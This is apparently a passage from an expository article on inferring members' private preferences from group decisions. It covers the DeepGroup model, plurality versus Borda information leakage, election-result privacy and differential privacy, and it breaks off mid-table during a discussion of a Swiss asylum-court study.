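∂*L*/∂*U*ₚ = (1/|*G*|) ∂*L*/∂*q*

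The right-hand side is the same for every member, so each decision moves all the members' embeddings in the same direction by the same amount. Only decisions by the members' other groups can move their embeddings apart.

A simpler version of the model shows this for the office dinners. Each diner has one number instead of 64, and σ(average) is the probability that a group has noodles. Everyone starts at 0, so the predicted probability of noodles is ½ for every dinner. The derivative of the loss with respect to the average is *ŷ* − *y*, which is −½ for a noodle dinner and +½ for a pizza dinner. With a step size of 1, each noodle dinner therefore raises its diners' numbers by ½ divided by the size of the group, and each pizza dinner lowers them by the same rule.

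| Diner | Monday, three people, noodles | Wednesday, two people, noodles | Friday, two people, pizza | Value after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1/6 | +1/4 | | +0.42 |
| Ben | +1/6 | | | +0.17 |
| Carla | +1/6 | | −1/4 | −0.08 |
| Dev | | +1/4 | | +0.25 |
| Eli | | | −1/4 | −0.25 |

After one step, Ana, Ben and Dev are on the noodle side and Carla and Eli are on the pizza side. This is the simplest explanation of the three dinners, the one without coin tosses. A second step moves Carla further towards pizza, to −0.16. Her Monday dinner pulled her towards noodles, but the smaller dinner on Friday counted for more, which is sensible because one person's wishes usually matter more in a pair than in a trio.

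If Carla had come only on Monday, her number would have stayed equal to Ben's however long the training lasted. In the full model the embeddings start at random values, so two people who belong to exactly the same groups have different embeddings. But they receive the same gradient at every step, so training never changes the difference *U*ₚ − *U*ᵣ. If the model predicts different favourites for them, the random starting values have determined who gets which. No method could distinguish two such people by their groups' decisions, whether they share one group or many.

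The mean-max-min variant sends different gradients to members of the same group. Only one member has the largest value of an entry, so the gradient from the maximum affects only that person. At the start of training, however, chance determines who that is. Members who appear in just one group may drift apart, but the distance between them is therefore no better evidence of their preferences.

### Asking about one person

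After training, the observer sets *G* = {*u*}. The average of one embedding is the embedding itself, so *q* = *U*ᵤ. The network scores every alternative for this *q*, and the highest-scoring one is the estimate of *u*'s top choice.

All the training groups had between two and ten members, so this last step is an extrapolation. Averaging makes it less drastic, because Ana alone has the same *q* as a group of six people with her embedding, and such a group would choose her favourite. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives general conditions under which a model's performance on small inputs carries over to larger ones. The model must treat equivalent inputs of different sizes alike, and it must give similar outputs for similar inputs. If repeating every member the same number of times produces an equivalent group, an average meets the first condition, but a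 sum would not.

However, groups of people with nearly identical embeddings may be rare in the training data. If embeddings vary independently between people, the averages for groups of six are spread only 1/√6, or 41 percent, as widely as individual embeddings, and the averages for pairs 71 percent as widely. Many individuals will therefore lie further from the centre than almost any group in the training data, in a region where the recorded decisions constrain the network's scores only indirectly. The mean-max-min variant makes the mismatch worse, because for one person the largest and smallest values are the same in all 64 entries.

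The closest evidence on whether this matters comes from image recognition. In *Learning from Majority Label*, Kaito, Matsuo and colleagues (2025) sorted pictures into artificial groups and labeled each group with the most common class among its pictures. They trained networks on these group labels and tested them on individual pictures. One of their comparison methods, much like DeepGroup, averages the pictures' features and classifies the result. When the most common class made up at least 60 percent of each group, this method classified 99.8 percent of groups correctly but only 60.0 percent of individual pictures, averaged over four datasets. Kaito and colleagues attribute the gap to training the classifier on averaged features but testing it on those of individual pictures.

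The paper's own method, the Counting Network, classifies each picture separately, sharpens each result until it is close to a single vote, and adds up the votes. With a further step that removes some likely minority pictures from the training groups, it reached 74.8 percent accuracy on individual pictures and almost the same accuracy on groups. Because the network classifies individual pictures throughout training, it doesn't have to extrapolate when given a single picture. But the design assumes that the most common class in a group decides its label, as in plurality voting.

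These percentages do not carry over to people, because pictures of cats share visible features, whereas DeepGroup has information about a person only through their groups. But with people too, a model can predict nearly every group's label and still misjudge many of the individuals.

### How many groups each person must join

No method can recover members' preferences unless the group's decisions contain enough information about them. Suppose there are ten alternatives, and each person's favourite is equally likely to be any of them, independently of everyone else's. Specifying one person's favourite then takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A group decision also has ten possible values, so it provides at most about 3.32 bits.

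Let κ, the *participation factor*, be the number of different groups each person takes part in. If groups average six members, *n* people produce *n*κ/6 decisions, or κ/6 per person. To reveal every favourite, the decisions must contain at least as much information as the favourites:

(κ/6) × 3.32 ≥ 3.32

So κ must be at least 6. The number of alternatives cancels out, and on these assumptions everyone has to join at least as many groups as the average group has members. If κ is smaller, some information is missing, and Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives an upper limit on the average share of favourites that any method could get right. The table gives these limits for 5,000 people and the five values of κ that Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari used.

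| κ | Decisions | Most information per person | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 833 | 0.55 bits | 44% |
| 3 | 2,500 | 1.66 bits | 74% |
| 5 | 4,167 | 2.77 bits | 93% |
| 10 | 8,333 | 5.54 bits | none |
| 20 | 16,667 | 11.07 bits | none |

At κ = 1, the very crude method of assuming that every member wanted what the group chose comes fairly close to the ceiling. If six people with independent, equally likely favourites decide by plurality, the winning alternative is the favourite of 2.02 of them on average, so the method is right about 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for blind guessing.

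Six groups per person may still be far too few. The calculation assumes that each group is equally likely to reach any of the ten results, whatever the other groups have decided, so that every decision reveals something new. It also doesn't account for members whose wishes never affect a result, such as the lone dissenter among the five judges.

Shared tastes lower the minimum number of groups per person, because each favourite takes fewer bits to specify. If half of all people have the same favourite and the other half divide evenly among the remaining nine alternatives, a favourite takes only 2.58 bits, and the minimum falls to about 4.7. However, each decision also becomes more predictable and so carries less information. The minimum falls furthest when people with the same favourite meet in the same groups. If every group were unanimous, one decision would reveal the favourites of all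 its members, and κ = 1 would be enough.

### Experiments with simulated groups

Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari had no access to suitable records of real groups, so they combined real preferences with simulated groups. The preferences came from a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi and from ballots in three constituencies in the 2002 Irish election.

| Dataset | Alternatives | People | Rankings |
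|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | 5,000 | complete |
| Dublin West | 9 | 29,989 | partial |
| Dublin North | 12 | 43,942 | partial |
| Meath | 14 | 64,081 | partial |

For each simulation, they drew 5,000 people from a dataset, divided them at random into groups of two to ten, and repeated the division κ times, with κ set to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20. They calculated each group's choice under plurality, under Borda, or under one of the two picked at random for each group, and broke ties at random. The model received the groups and their choices, but not the rankings or the rule. They created 20 simulated datasets for each setting and averaged the results.

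To test reverse social choice, the researchers trained DeepGroup on all the groups and then used it to predict each person's top choice individually. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the option that person had actually ranked first. Accuracy rose with κ in all four datasets and under every rule, and was higher for plurality than for Borda. The researchers present the accuracies in graphs, without exact values.

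More participation helps because it separates members' embeddings and adds information, but in these experiments it also meant more training. With groups averaging six members, the sushi data would contain about 8,300 pairs of a group and an alternative at κ = 1 and about 167,000 at κ = 20. At 4,096 pairs per step and 100 passes through the data, training would take about 300 steps in the first case and 4,100 in the second. Part of the improvement could therefore come from longer training. Giving every setting the same number of steps would test this.

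Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari compared DeepGroup with other methods only on group decision prediction, where they trained on 70 percent of the groups and tested on the rest. They used four baselines:

- AGREE, an earlier neural network for group recommendation, which they adapted by withholding the individual preferences it normally uses
- the most popular decision in the training data
- the decision of the training group that shares the most members with the new group
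- a simulated plurality vote, which guesses each member's favourite by picking one of that person's earlier groups at random and taking its decision

DeepGroup did about as well as these baselines at κ = 1 and better from κ = 3 onwards. At κ = 20, its accuracy on the Irish data was roughly double that of the best baseline. AGREE also improved as κ increased but remained well behind DeepGroup, and the three simpler methods hardly improved.

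The tie at κ = 1 was almost inevitable. When everyone belongs to exactly one group, no member of a test group appears in the training data. DeepGroup gives these unseen members the average of all the embeddings it has learned, so every test group has the same *q* and receives the same prediction. The simulated vote also falls back on the most popular decision in this case.

The published graph for reverse social choice shows only DeepGroup. Its estimates improve as people join more groups, but the results don't show that they are better than estimates made without a neural network. An obvious comparison was already available in the first step of the simulated vote, which guesses each member's favourite from one of their groups. Using the most common decision among all of a person's groups would be a slightly stronger alternative.

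### Like-minded groups

In a separate experiment, Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari varied how similar the members' rankings were. They measured the similarity of two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of alternatives that the two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They created 1,000 groups in which every two members had a τ of at least 0.5, meaning that they agreed on at least three quarters of the pairs, and another 1,000 in which every two members had a τ of at most −0.5. DeepGroup predicted group decisions and inferred members' favourites more accurately for the similar groups. The researchers explain that the decision of a like-minded group represents all its members well, and conclude that such groups reveal the most about their members.

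Kaito and colleagues found a similar pattern with pictures. Their full method classified 74.8 percent of individual pictures correctly when the most common class made up at least 60 percent of each group, but only 50.1 percent when it made up at most 40 percent.

On the sushi data, however, the comparison involves more than similarity. The dissimilar groups must all have been pairs, even though the intended sizes ranged from two to ten, because three people cannot all disagree with one another strongly enough. For any two kinds of sushi, at least two of the three people must choose the same order, so at most two of the three pairs of people can disagree. Averaged over all kinds of sushi, the three pairs of people therefore disagree on at most two thirds of the comparisons, but a τ of −0.5 requires disagreement on three quarters.

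The survey included 5,000 people, but a thousand pairs have only 2,000 places, so most of those who appeared probably did so only once. When a pair with different favourites decides by plurality, a coin toss breaks the tie, and the result doesn't show which member got their way. The similar groups could be larger, so each person could appear more often. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore be due to group size and how often each person appeared.

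The conclusion about privacy is still plausible, and it does not depend on neural networks. If outsiders know that a committee's members think alike, they can assume that each member agreed with the decision.

### The lack of tests on real groups

Testing reverse social choice on real people requires a record of overlapping groups, their decisions and their members' own choices. The researcher would hide the members' choices from the model, then use them to check its predictions. Mokhtari and Smits (2026), in *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups*, know of only two real datasets that contain individual choices, group choices and group membership: CAMRa2011, which covers films watched by households, and one from the Chinese travel website Mafengwo. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of reverse social choice on either dataset.

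Research on group recommendation still mostly works forward, from individual preferences to group choices. In *Rank-Constrained Deep Matrix Completion for Group Recommendation*, Ibrahim, Csató and Saidu (2026) start from individuals' ratings of films and books and learn how to combine them for a group. Simulated groups also remain common. *Enhanced Influence-aware Group Recommendation for Online Media Propagation* (2025), for example, uses groups constructed from users of Yelp, MovieLens and Mafengwo. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* uses 79 real groups, whose 282 members stated their own preferences and chose a travel destination together with their group. But each person belonged to only one group, so the decisions alone could not show which member of a group held which preferences.

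The two real datasets also raise a doubt about asking DeepGroup to infer people's preferences from group decisions. Mokhtari and Smits report that the choices people make alone and those they make as group members differ considerably in CAMRa2011 but are similar in Mafengwo. A large difference can arise because people adapt to their company, as parents may when they watch a film with their children. It can also arise because the group outvoted them, since Mokhtari and Smits count a group's choice as a choice by each of its members. DeepGroup can in principle allow for outvoting, but not for people whose wishes change with their company, because it has only one embedding per person.

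Mokhtari and Smits propose a model that gives each person a second representation for group settings, obtained by multiplying each entry of the person's embedding by a learned factor. They tested it on simulated data that imitate the two real datasets. Learning these factors requires examples of what the same people choose alone, which an observer in reverse social choice does not have. If Ana likes noodles only when she eats with colleagues, DeepGroup could still predict noodles for her as a group of one, and data from more office dinners would not correct the error.

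## What plurality and Borda outcomes reveal about members

DeepGroup recovered members' favourites more accurately from plurality decisions than from Borda decisions. Its accuracy was in between when groups used a mixture of the two rules, and Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari describe the network as still effective in that case. DeepGroup's lead over the other methods in predicting new groups' decisions also seemed largest for plurality and smallest for Borda.

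They conclude that plurality decisions reveal more about members' private preferences than Borda decisions do. They call the result for individuals surprising, since one might expect Borda to reveal more because it uses each member's whole ranking, while plurality uses only the first choice. They leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

### Why favourites are easier to recover under plurality

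Suppose an observer guesses that every member's favourite is the alternative the group chose. The number of members for whom this guess is right is that alternative's plurality score. Plurality chooses the alternative with the highest score, so no other choice would make the guess right for more members.

So no other rule can make this guess right for more members of a group than plurality does. In the five-member example where plurality picks *a* and Borda picks *b*, the guess is right for three members under plurality and two under Borda. The proof needs no assumption about how tastes vary, and it holds for groups of any size and any number of alternatives.

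The proof also explains the result for mixed rules. If each group tosses a coin to choose between plurality and Borda, the expected accuracy of the guess is exactly halfway between its accuracy under the two rules. The loss is small where the rules usually agree. With three members, three alternatives and all rankings equally likely, they pick the same winner 81 percent of the time, even if each rule breaks its ties with a separate draw. In other populations, they can agree less often. *How Likely Are Two Voting Rules Different?* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies how large the probability of disagreement between two rules can get, including the extreme case in which plurality picks an alternative that would lose to each of the others in a two-way contest.

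DeepGroup combines evidence from several groups, so the proof covers only the evidence from each group taken separately. A small example, worked in full, shows what happens when someone joins more than one group.

### A group of three

If three members each rank three alternatives, all 216 profiles are equally likely, and ties are broken at random, how likely is a given member to rank the winner first, second or third?

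| The winner is the member's | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| first choice | 136/216 = 63.0% | 133/216 = 61.6% |
| second choice | 40/216 = 18.5% | 58/216 = 26.9% |
| last choice | 40/216 = 18.5% | 25/216 = 11.6% |

Under plurality, the result depends only on the members' first choices, and those of the other two members can combine in nine ways. In five of these, at least one of them shares the member's favourite, so it wins. In two, they agree on a different alternative, which wins. In the remaining two, all three members have different favourites, and the member's favourite wins the random tie-break one time in three. The probability that the member's favourite wins is therefore (5 + 2/3)/9, or 63.0 percent. The other two alternatives split the remaining probability equally, because how the member ranks them doesn't affect a plurality vote.

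Under Borda, if the member ranks the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, the other two members can have 36 pairs of rankings. Alternative *a* wins outright in 20 of these, ties with one other alternative in three, and ties with both in two. Its probability of winning is (20 + 3/2 + 2/3)/36, or 61.6 percent.

The difference of 1.4 percentage points comes from 18 of the 216 profiles, those in which two members rank *a* over *b* over *c* and the third ranks *b* over *c* over *a*, or the same with the letters exchanged. Plurality picks *a*. Under Borda, *a* and *b* tie with four points each, and if *b* wins the draw, one member gets their first choice instead of two. In all the other profiles, the two rules give the same number of members their first choice on average.

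The second row of the table matters more once the member joins several groups. Under Borda, a member's second choice wins fairly often, so an observer may mistake it for the favourite. Suppose the member decides with two new companions each time, and the observer guesses the most common of five decisions, breaking ties at random. The guess is right 80.8 percent of the time under plurality and 77.7 percent under Borda, a gap more than twice as large as with one decision. DeepGroup's method is more elaborate than counting decisions, but it has to separate first choices from second choices using the same evidence, which probably contributes to its lower accuracy under Borda.

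### Measuring the leak in bits

The accuracy of guesses about favourites is only one measure of leakage. A more general one is *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning an outcome *W* reduces uncertainty about some unknown *X*:

I(*X*; *W*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *W*)

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

The *entropy* of *X*, H(*X*), measures in bits how uncertain the observer is about *X* before learning the outcome *W*. H(*X* | *W*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the outcome reveals nothing about *X*, the mutual information is zero.

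In the group of three, each alternative is equally likely to be a given member's favourite before the decision, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. After a plurality decision, the winner has a 63.0 percent probability of being that member's favourite, and the other two have 18.5 percent each. The entropy falls to 1.321 bits, so the decision reveals 0.264 bits. After a Borda decision, the probabilities are 61.6, 19.2 and 19.2 percent and the entropy is 1.345 bits, so the decision reveals 0.240 bits.

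The same calculation works for the member's last choice and for the whole ranking.

| Bits revealed about the member's | Plurality winner | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| first choice | 0.264 | 0.240 |
| last choice | 0.079 | 0.184 |
| whole ranking | 0.264 | 0.285 |

A plurality decision reveals more about a member's first choice than a Borda decision does, but less about their full ranking. Everything that a plurality decision reveals concerns first choices, while a Borda decision reveals 0.240 bits about the first choice and another 0.045 bits about the order of the remaining two alternatives. Borda also reveals more than twice as much as plurality about the last choice, because the Borda winner is seldom the member's last choice. A member of a promotion committee may care more about hiding which candidate they most opposed than which one they favoured, and plurality protects such a member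 better.

A single Borda decision has higher mutual information with a member's ranking than a single plurality decision, but plurality is slightly worse for privacy if only a completely correct guess counts. An observer who has to name the member's exact ranking would put the winner first and guess the rest. This succeeds 31.5 percent of the time under plurality and 30.8 percent under Borda.

Over many decisions, Borda reveals far more than plurality. If the member has new companions each time, their first, second and last choices win under Borda with frequencies approaching 61.6, 26.9 and 11.6 percent, so the observer can eventually infer the whole ranking. Under plurality, the second and last choices both win with frequencies approaching 18.5 percent. No number of plurality decisions can identify a member's second choice, because second choices never affect the outcome.

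All these figures assume that every ranking is equally likely. When tastes are related, the observer can infer more. If nearly everyone who prefers tuna also likes salmon, evidence that Ana's favourite is tuna is also evidence about her second choice, whichever rule her groups use.

### The effect of group size

With two alternatives, plurality and Borda are the same rule, which makes it easy to see how a decision reveals less about each member as the group grows. Suppose an odd number of people vote, each equally likely to want either option. If the others split evenly, the member is pivotal and the group chooses what the member wants. Otherwise the member's vote makes no difference, and the decision matches it half the time by luck. The probability of a match is therefore

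½ + ½ × Pr(the others split evenly)

The other members split evenly half the time in a group of three, 27.3 percent of the time in a group of nine and 8.0 percent of the time in a group of 101. The last column of the table shows how many decisions an observer would need to infer the member's vote with 95 percent accuracy by taking the more common result, assuming that the member's vote never changes and that the other members are new for each decision.

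| Group size | Decision matches the member | Bits about the member | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.189 | 9 |
| 9 | 63.7% | 0.055 | about 35 |
| 101 | 54.0% | 0.0046 | about 425 |

In large groups of *n* members, the excess over 50 percent shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, and the information from each decision shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The observer therefore needs roughly in proportion to *n* decisions. If each group publishes only its decisions, a jury or a panel of judges hides its members' preferences much less well than a parliament does.

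### Publishing totals or a full ranking

Many groups publish more than the winner. A club may announce its candidates' finishing order, and an election authority usually publishes vote totals. In the group of three, with ties in the order broken at random, the member's exposure rises as follows.

| What the group publishes | Plurality, bits about first choice or whole ranking | Borda, bits about first choice | Borda, bits about whole ranking |
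|---|---|---|---|
| the winner | 0.264 | 0.240 | 0.285 |
| the order of all three alternatives | 0.367 | 0.285 | 0.397 |
| the score totals | 0.621 | 0.473 | 0.730 |

Publishing totals more than doubles the leak under both rules, but plurality totals do not help an observer guess favourites correctly more often. The best guess is still the winner, or any alternative if there is a three-way tie, and it is right 63.0 percent of the time on average. With the totals, however, the observer can tell when to trust the guess, which is valuable to someone who wants to expose or punish particular members. The guess is certain to be right after a vote of three to none, which happens in one group out of nine. After a vote of two to one it is right with probability two thirds, and after a three-way tie it is no better than chance.

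Borda totals can reveal even more. Totals of 6, 3 and 0 are possible only if all three members have the same ranking. Totals of 5, 4 and 0 show that everyone ranked the same alternative last. But totals of 3, 3 and 3 reveal nothing about any individual member's ranking.

When groups overlap, an observer can combine their totals. If a committee reports four votes for *a* and the same committee without Ana reports three, Ana wanted *a*. *Privocracy* (2026), a design for online voting, analyzes how such evidence accumulates. Each published tally is one more equation that the secret votes must satisfy, so it can only shrink the set of possible votes. The system therefore counts votes inside a protected area of a processor and releases a single bit, whether the proposal passed, so that tallies no longer reveal votes. But when the membership changes from vote to vote, single bits can be enough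 to reveal votes, as with the four judges whose votes an observer could work out from three decisions.

Statisticians have calculated how many totals it takes to reveal everyone. In the *pooled data problem*, each person has one of *d* types, and an observer learns how many people of each type there are in various random groups. If a person's type is their favourite alternative, these counts are plurality totals. El Alaoui, Ramdas and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding from Pooled Data*, mention privacy as one reason to study the problem, from the point of view of an attacker or of someone guarding the data. They proved upper and lower bounds on the number of groups required, and Scarlett and Cevher (2017), in *Phase Transitions in the Pooled Data Problem*, closed the gap between them. For *N* people and *d* equally common types, the threshold is approximately

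[2 ln *d* / (*d* − 1)] × *N* / ln *N*

Each group must include every person with the same fixed probability, such as one half. In large populations, an observer with slightly more totals than the threshold can almost certainly determine everyone's favourite, while one with slightly fewer will almost certainly make at least one mistake. For 5,000 people and ten equally popular alternatives, the formula gives a threshold of about 300 totals. If the groups announced only their winners, the observer would need at least 5,000 decisions to determine every favourite, because each decision carries at most as much information as one person's favourite.

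Large groups therefore offer much less protection when they publish totals. If 2,500 people choose between two options, the winner carries at most one bit of information, while the exact tally carries about 6.7. But this information can be hard to extract. El Alaoui and colleagues report that a fast algorithm needs a number of totals proportional to *N*, which exceeds the threshold by a factor of about ln *N*. Errors in the totals make the task harder. Scarlett and Cevher show that the observer needs at least on the order of *N* ln *N* totals if random errors are about as large as the natural variation in the counts.

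### Votes revealed by published election results

Real elections also produce overlapping groups, because many people vote at the same place year after year. *Breaching the Privacy of Israel's Paper Ballot Voting System* (2016) describes an attack that combines the published results for each ballot box, political parties' records of when people voted, and regular counts of the ballot papers left in the tray. Each source narrows down the votes a person could have cast, and comparing several elections narrows them down further. In simulations with three elections and a count every half hour, the attack recovered the votes of up to 63 percent of voters. It was not tested on real voters because too little data about individuals was available. Evidence from earlier elections is also less useful for people who change their minds.

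With a single election, certainty requires unanimity. If voters in a reporting unit decide independently, and a share *w*ₕ of the wider population supports candidate *h*, then the expected number of people in a unit of *N* voters whose votes the results reveal is

*N* × Σₕ *w*ₕᴺ

*Privacy Violations in Election Results* derives this formula and shows how quickly the risk falls as units grow. If one candidate leads a contest by 70 to 30 percent, the result from a unit of three voters would reveal 1.11 votes on average, more than a third of the total. In a unit of 22, it would reveal fewer than 0.01 on average.

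The paper then measures the risk in Maricopa County, Arizona, where 2,089,563 people voted in the 2020 general election. Their ballots covered about 60 contests, and the authors counted the voters who would have at least one choice become public.

| Level at which officials report results | Voters with a revealed choice | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| precinct and method of voting | 1,088 | 0.05% |
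| individual anonymous ballots | 3,492 | 0.17% |

The county reports results by precinct and method of voting. Even publishing every ballot would reveal the choices of fewer than two voters in a thousand, but the risk is very uneven. Provisional ballots, which officials offer to people whose names are missing from the precinct's register, make up 0.3 percent of all ballots but nearly half of those with a revealed choice. The county treats them as separate methods of voting, which creates very small reporting units.

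Fellow voters can learn more than outsiders. If 19 people in a unit voted for Trump and one voted for Biden, the Biden voter knows how all the others voted. With results by precinct, this kind of inference exposes another 56 voters in Maricopa. The inference is much more common in small committees, where it does not require totals. When three people choose between two options by majority, a voter on the losing side knows how both of the others voted.

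*Privacy in elections* (McIver, Rabehaja and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion using measures of information flow. Publishing detailed results does little harm to some kinds of privacy, but for others it can reveal a great deal, so reporting in small batches is a problem.

*Votes can be confidently bought in some ranked ballot elections* argues that ranked ballots pose a special danger to secrecy because they contain more information. Where officials publish individual ballots, a vote buyer could ask someone to rank one candidate first and the others in an unusual order, then look for that order in the published data.

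### Differential privacy

The best-known formal standard for limiting such inferences is *differential privacy*. It requires that no one person's vote make much difference to the probability of any published outcome. Let *M* be a procedure that turns a profile into an outcome, possibly with some randomness. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every two profiles *X* and *X*′ that differ in one person's vote and every set *S* of outcomes,

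Pr[*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*X*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, an observer who thinks Ana is equally likely to have cast either of two votes can be at most 73 percent sure which one she cast after seeing the outcome. This holds even if the observer knows how everyone else voted. A looser version of the standard adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures.

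Ordinary voting rules fail this test. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *How Private Are Commonly-Used Voting Rules?*, give the example of three people who vote *a*, *a* and *b* under plurality. If the first voter switches to *b*, the probability that *a* wins falls from 1 to 0, and no finite ε makes 1 ≤ e^ε × 0. The looser version of the test would need a δ of at least 1, which any rule satisfies. The failure matters in practice because an observer who has worked out from social media that everyone except Alice splits evenly can infer Alice's vote from the winner.

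A group can meet the standard by sometimes announcing the wrong winner. Hillebrand and colleagues give a general method based on the *margin of victory*, the smallest number of voters who would have to change their votes to change the result. If the margin is *k*, the method picks the true winner with a probability proportional to 1 and each other alternative with a probability proportional to e^(−ε*k*/2). It works for any rule, and a computer can carry it out quickly for all scoring rules, including plurality and Borda. They prove that it announces the true winner with probability at least 1 − γ whenever the margin is at least

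(2/ε) ln((*m* + 1)/γ) + 1

where *m* is the number of alternatives. With three alternatives, ε = 1 and γ = 0.05, the margin must be at least ten voters. In a city election this is negligible. A committee of nine cannot reach it even when it is unanimous, because five members could overturn the decision.

This method requires a trusted official who sees the real votes. If voters trust nobody and each randomises their vote before sending it, the necessary margin for plurality grows roughly as the square root of the number of voters. For a million voters, the margin must be on the order of a thousand or more, depending on ε.

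Liu and colleagues argue that a wrong winner is unacceptable in important elections, so they measure how much privacy the ordinary rules provide when the observer is uncertain about the other votes. They assume that the observer treats each vote as an independent draw from a known distribution. They then calculate the most that one person can change the probability of any outcome by voting differently, which is the smallest δ the rule achieves when ε is zero. For three alternatives, equally likely rankings and up to 50 voters, they find that Borda is the least private of five common rules. Plurality is the second most private, after a rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top two choices.

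Liu and colleagues find plurality more private than Borda, while DeepGroup finds it less private, but the two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues compare whole rankings. In the group of three, a member who switches from *a*, *b*, *c* to the opposite ranking lowers the chance that *a* wins under Borda from 61.6 to 11.6 percent, a change of 0.500. Under plurality, the largest possible change is from 63.0 to 18.5 percent, or 0.444. DeepGroup estimates only first choices. If we average over the order of the other two alternatives, changing the first choice from *a* to *b* lowers the chance that *a* wins by 0.424 under Borda and 0.444 under plurality, so plurality leaks more about first choices by this measure too.

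In *How Private Is Your Voting?* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues also calculate the effect of publishing scores. At 50 voters, their fitted formulas give 0.108 for a plurality winner and 0.137 for plurality totals. The corresponding figures for Borda are 0.121 and 0.158.

These numbers fall only as 1/√*n* when opinion is evenly divided, but exponentially when one side has a clear lead, because a single vote then rarely changes the result. With two options and 101 voters, each voter has an 8.0 percent chance of being pivotal if support is even, but a 1.0 percent chance if everyone favours *a* with probability 0.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that many common rules protect voters well in natural settings. That is reassuring for a national election, but less so for a panel of three, where one vote can change the probability of an outcome by nearly half.

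Their result for one-sided electorates is consistent with the DeepGroup finding that like-minded groups reveal the most, because the two assume different prior knowledge. Their observer already knows how opinion is distributed, so a decision that confirms it reveals nothing new about Ana. DeepGroup is not given this distribution and learns the group's shared taste from its decisions. It would have learned the same thing if Ana had not taken part. Differential privacy limits what her own vote reveals, but it does not prevent anyone from inferring her preferences from those of people like her.

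The protection also weakens with each decision. If Ana takes part in twenty decisions, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 20, which allows the odds on her preferences to change by a factor of nearly 500 million. Keeping the total at 1 would require ε = 0.05 for each decision. At that level, with three alternatives, a unanimous group of three using Hillebrand and colleagues' method would announce its real choice 34 percent of the time, barely more often than if it chose at random.

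## Inferring preferences when the decision rule is unknown

The leakage figures for plurality and Borda are for an observer who knows which rule a group uses. For groups that meet in private, the official rule may be a poor guide to how they decide. In 2007, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals from rejected asylum seekers, ruled on the cases of two men from Guinea. Both said they had fled political persecution, and neither had identity papers. On 13 September, a panel of three judges dismissed the first man's appeal. On 23 October, the same three judges accepted the second man's appeal and sent his case back to the migration authority. Hangartner and colleagues, who describe the two cases, found few obvious differences in their merits. But the panel's chair had changed from a centre-right judge to a centrist one.

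Who chairs the panel should make no difference if it decides by majority, and who the other two judges are should make no difference if the chair decides alone. The court publishes neither votes nor dissents, so an observer has to infer both the rule and the judges' preferences from the same decisions. In UCL Uncovering Politics' *How Do Judges' Personal Views Affect Asylum Rulings?*, a podcast episode about the Swiss study, the host says he could imagine inferring either the rule or the preferences from the other, but that inferring both at once seemed extraordinary. Lauderdale, one of the study's three authors, replies that they took one rule at a time, assumed it was correct and estimated the preferences that would best explain the decisions. They then compared how well the rules fit, each with its own set of estimated preferences.

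### A threshold for each judge

The model places every appeal on a single scale of strength. Case *j* has position ψⱼ, where a smaller number means a stronger appeal, and judge *i* has a threshold θᵢ. A judge who decided alone would grant the appeal if ψⱼ < θᵢ, so strict judges have low thresholds and lenient judges have high ones. All judges therefore rank the appeals in the same order and disagree only about how strong an appeal must be to be granted. Thresholds are easier to interpret as *preferred grant rates*, the percentage of comparable appeals that each judge would grant alone.

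A panel has three thresholds but makes one decision. The decision rule is a function *f* that turns the three thresholds into a single threshold for the panel, which then grants the appeal if ψⱼ lies below it. Hangartner and colleagues considered four simple rules that the court's procedure makes at least vaguely plausible:

- Under majority rule, the median judge's threshold counts. If the median judge wants to grant an appeal, so does the more lenient colleague, and if the median judge wants to reject it, so does the stricter one.
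- If granting an appeal requires unanimity, the most restrictive judge's threshold counts.
- If rejecting an appeal requires unanimity, the most lenient judge's threshold counts.
- If the other two judges always sign the chair's draft, the chair's threshold counts.

They also included a mixture of majority rule and the chair's rule, because of how the court works. The chair studies the file and has a clerk draft a decision, which goes to the second judge and then to the third. Each can agree or propose changes, and the panel votes only if it can't reach a consensus. The chair has to study the case in any event, but the other two can save themselves a lot of work by trusting the draft. They may therefore sign some decisions that they would have opposed after a careful reading. In the mixture, the chair's threshold counts with probability λ and the median threshold with probability 1 − λ:

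πⱼ = λ Pr(ψⱼ < θ_chair) + (1 − λ) Pr(ψⱼ < θ_median)

Here πⱼ is the probability that the panel grants appeal *j*. Nobody observes the strength of an appeal directly, so the model treats it as a random draw and lets the chance of success vary with the appellant's country of origin. Let *y*ⱼ be 1 if the panel granted the appeal and 0 if it did not. The likelihood of all the decisions is then

*L* = Πⱼ πⱼ^*y*ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)^(1−*y*ⱼ)

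The computer searches for thresholds that make this product large, and in the mixture it also searches for a value of λ. A panel with a 13 percent chance of granting an appeal contributes a factor of 0.13 if it granted it and 0.87 if it did not.

### How decisions can distinguish the rules

Suppose a strict judge would grant 5 percent of appeals, a moderate judge 13 percent and a lenient judge 35 percent. They hear many appeals together and take turns as chair. The table shows the percentage of appeals the panel would grant under each rule, with λ = 0.45 for the mixture.

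| Rule | Strict judge chairs | Moderate judge chairs | Lenient judge chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| most restrictive judge decides | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| most lenient judge decides | 35 | 35 | 35 |
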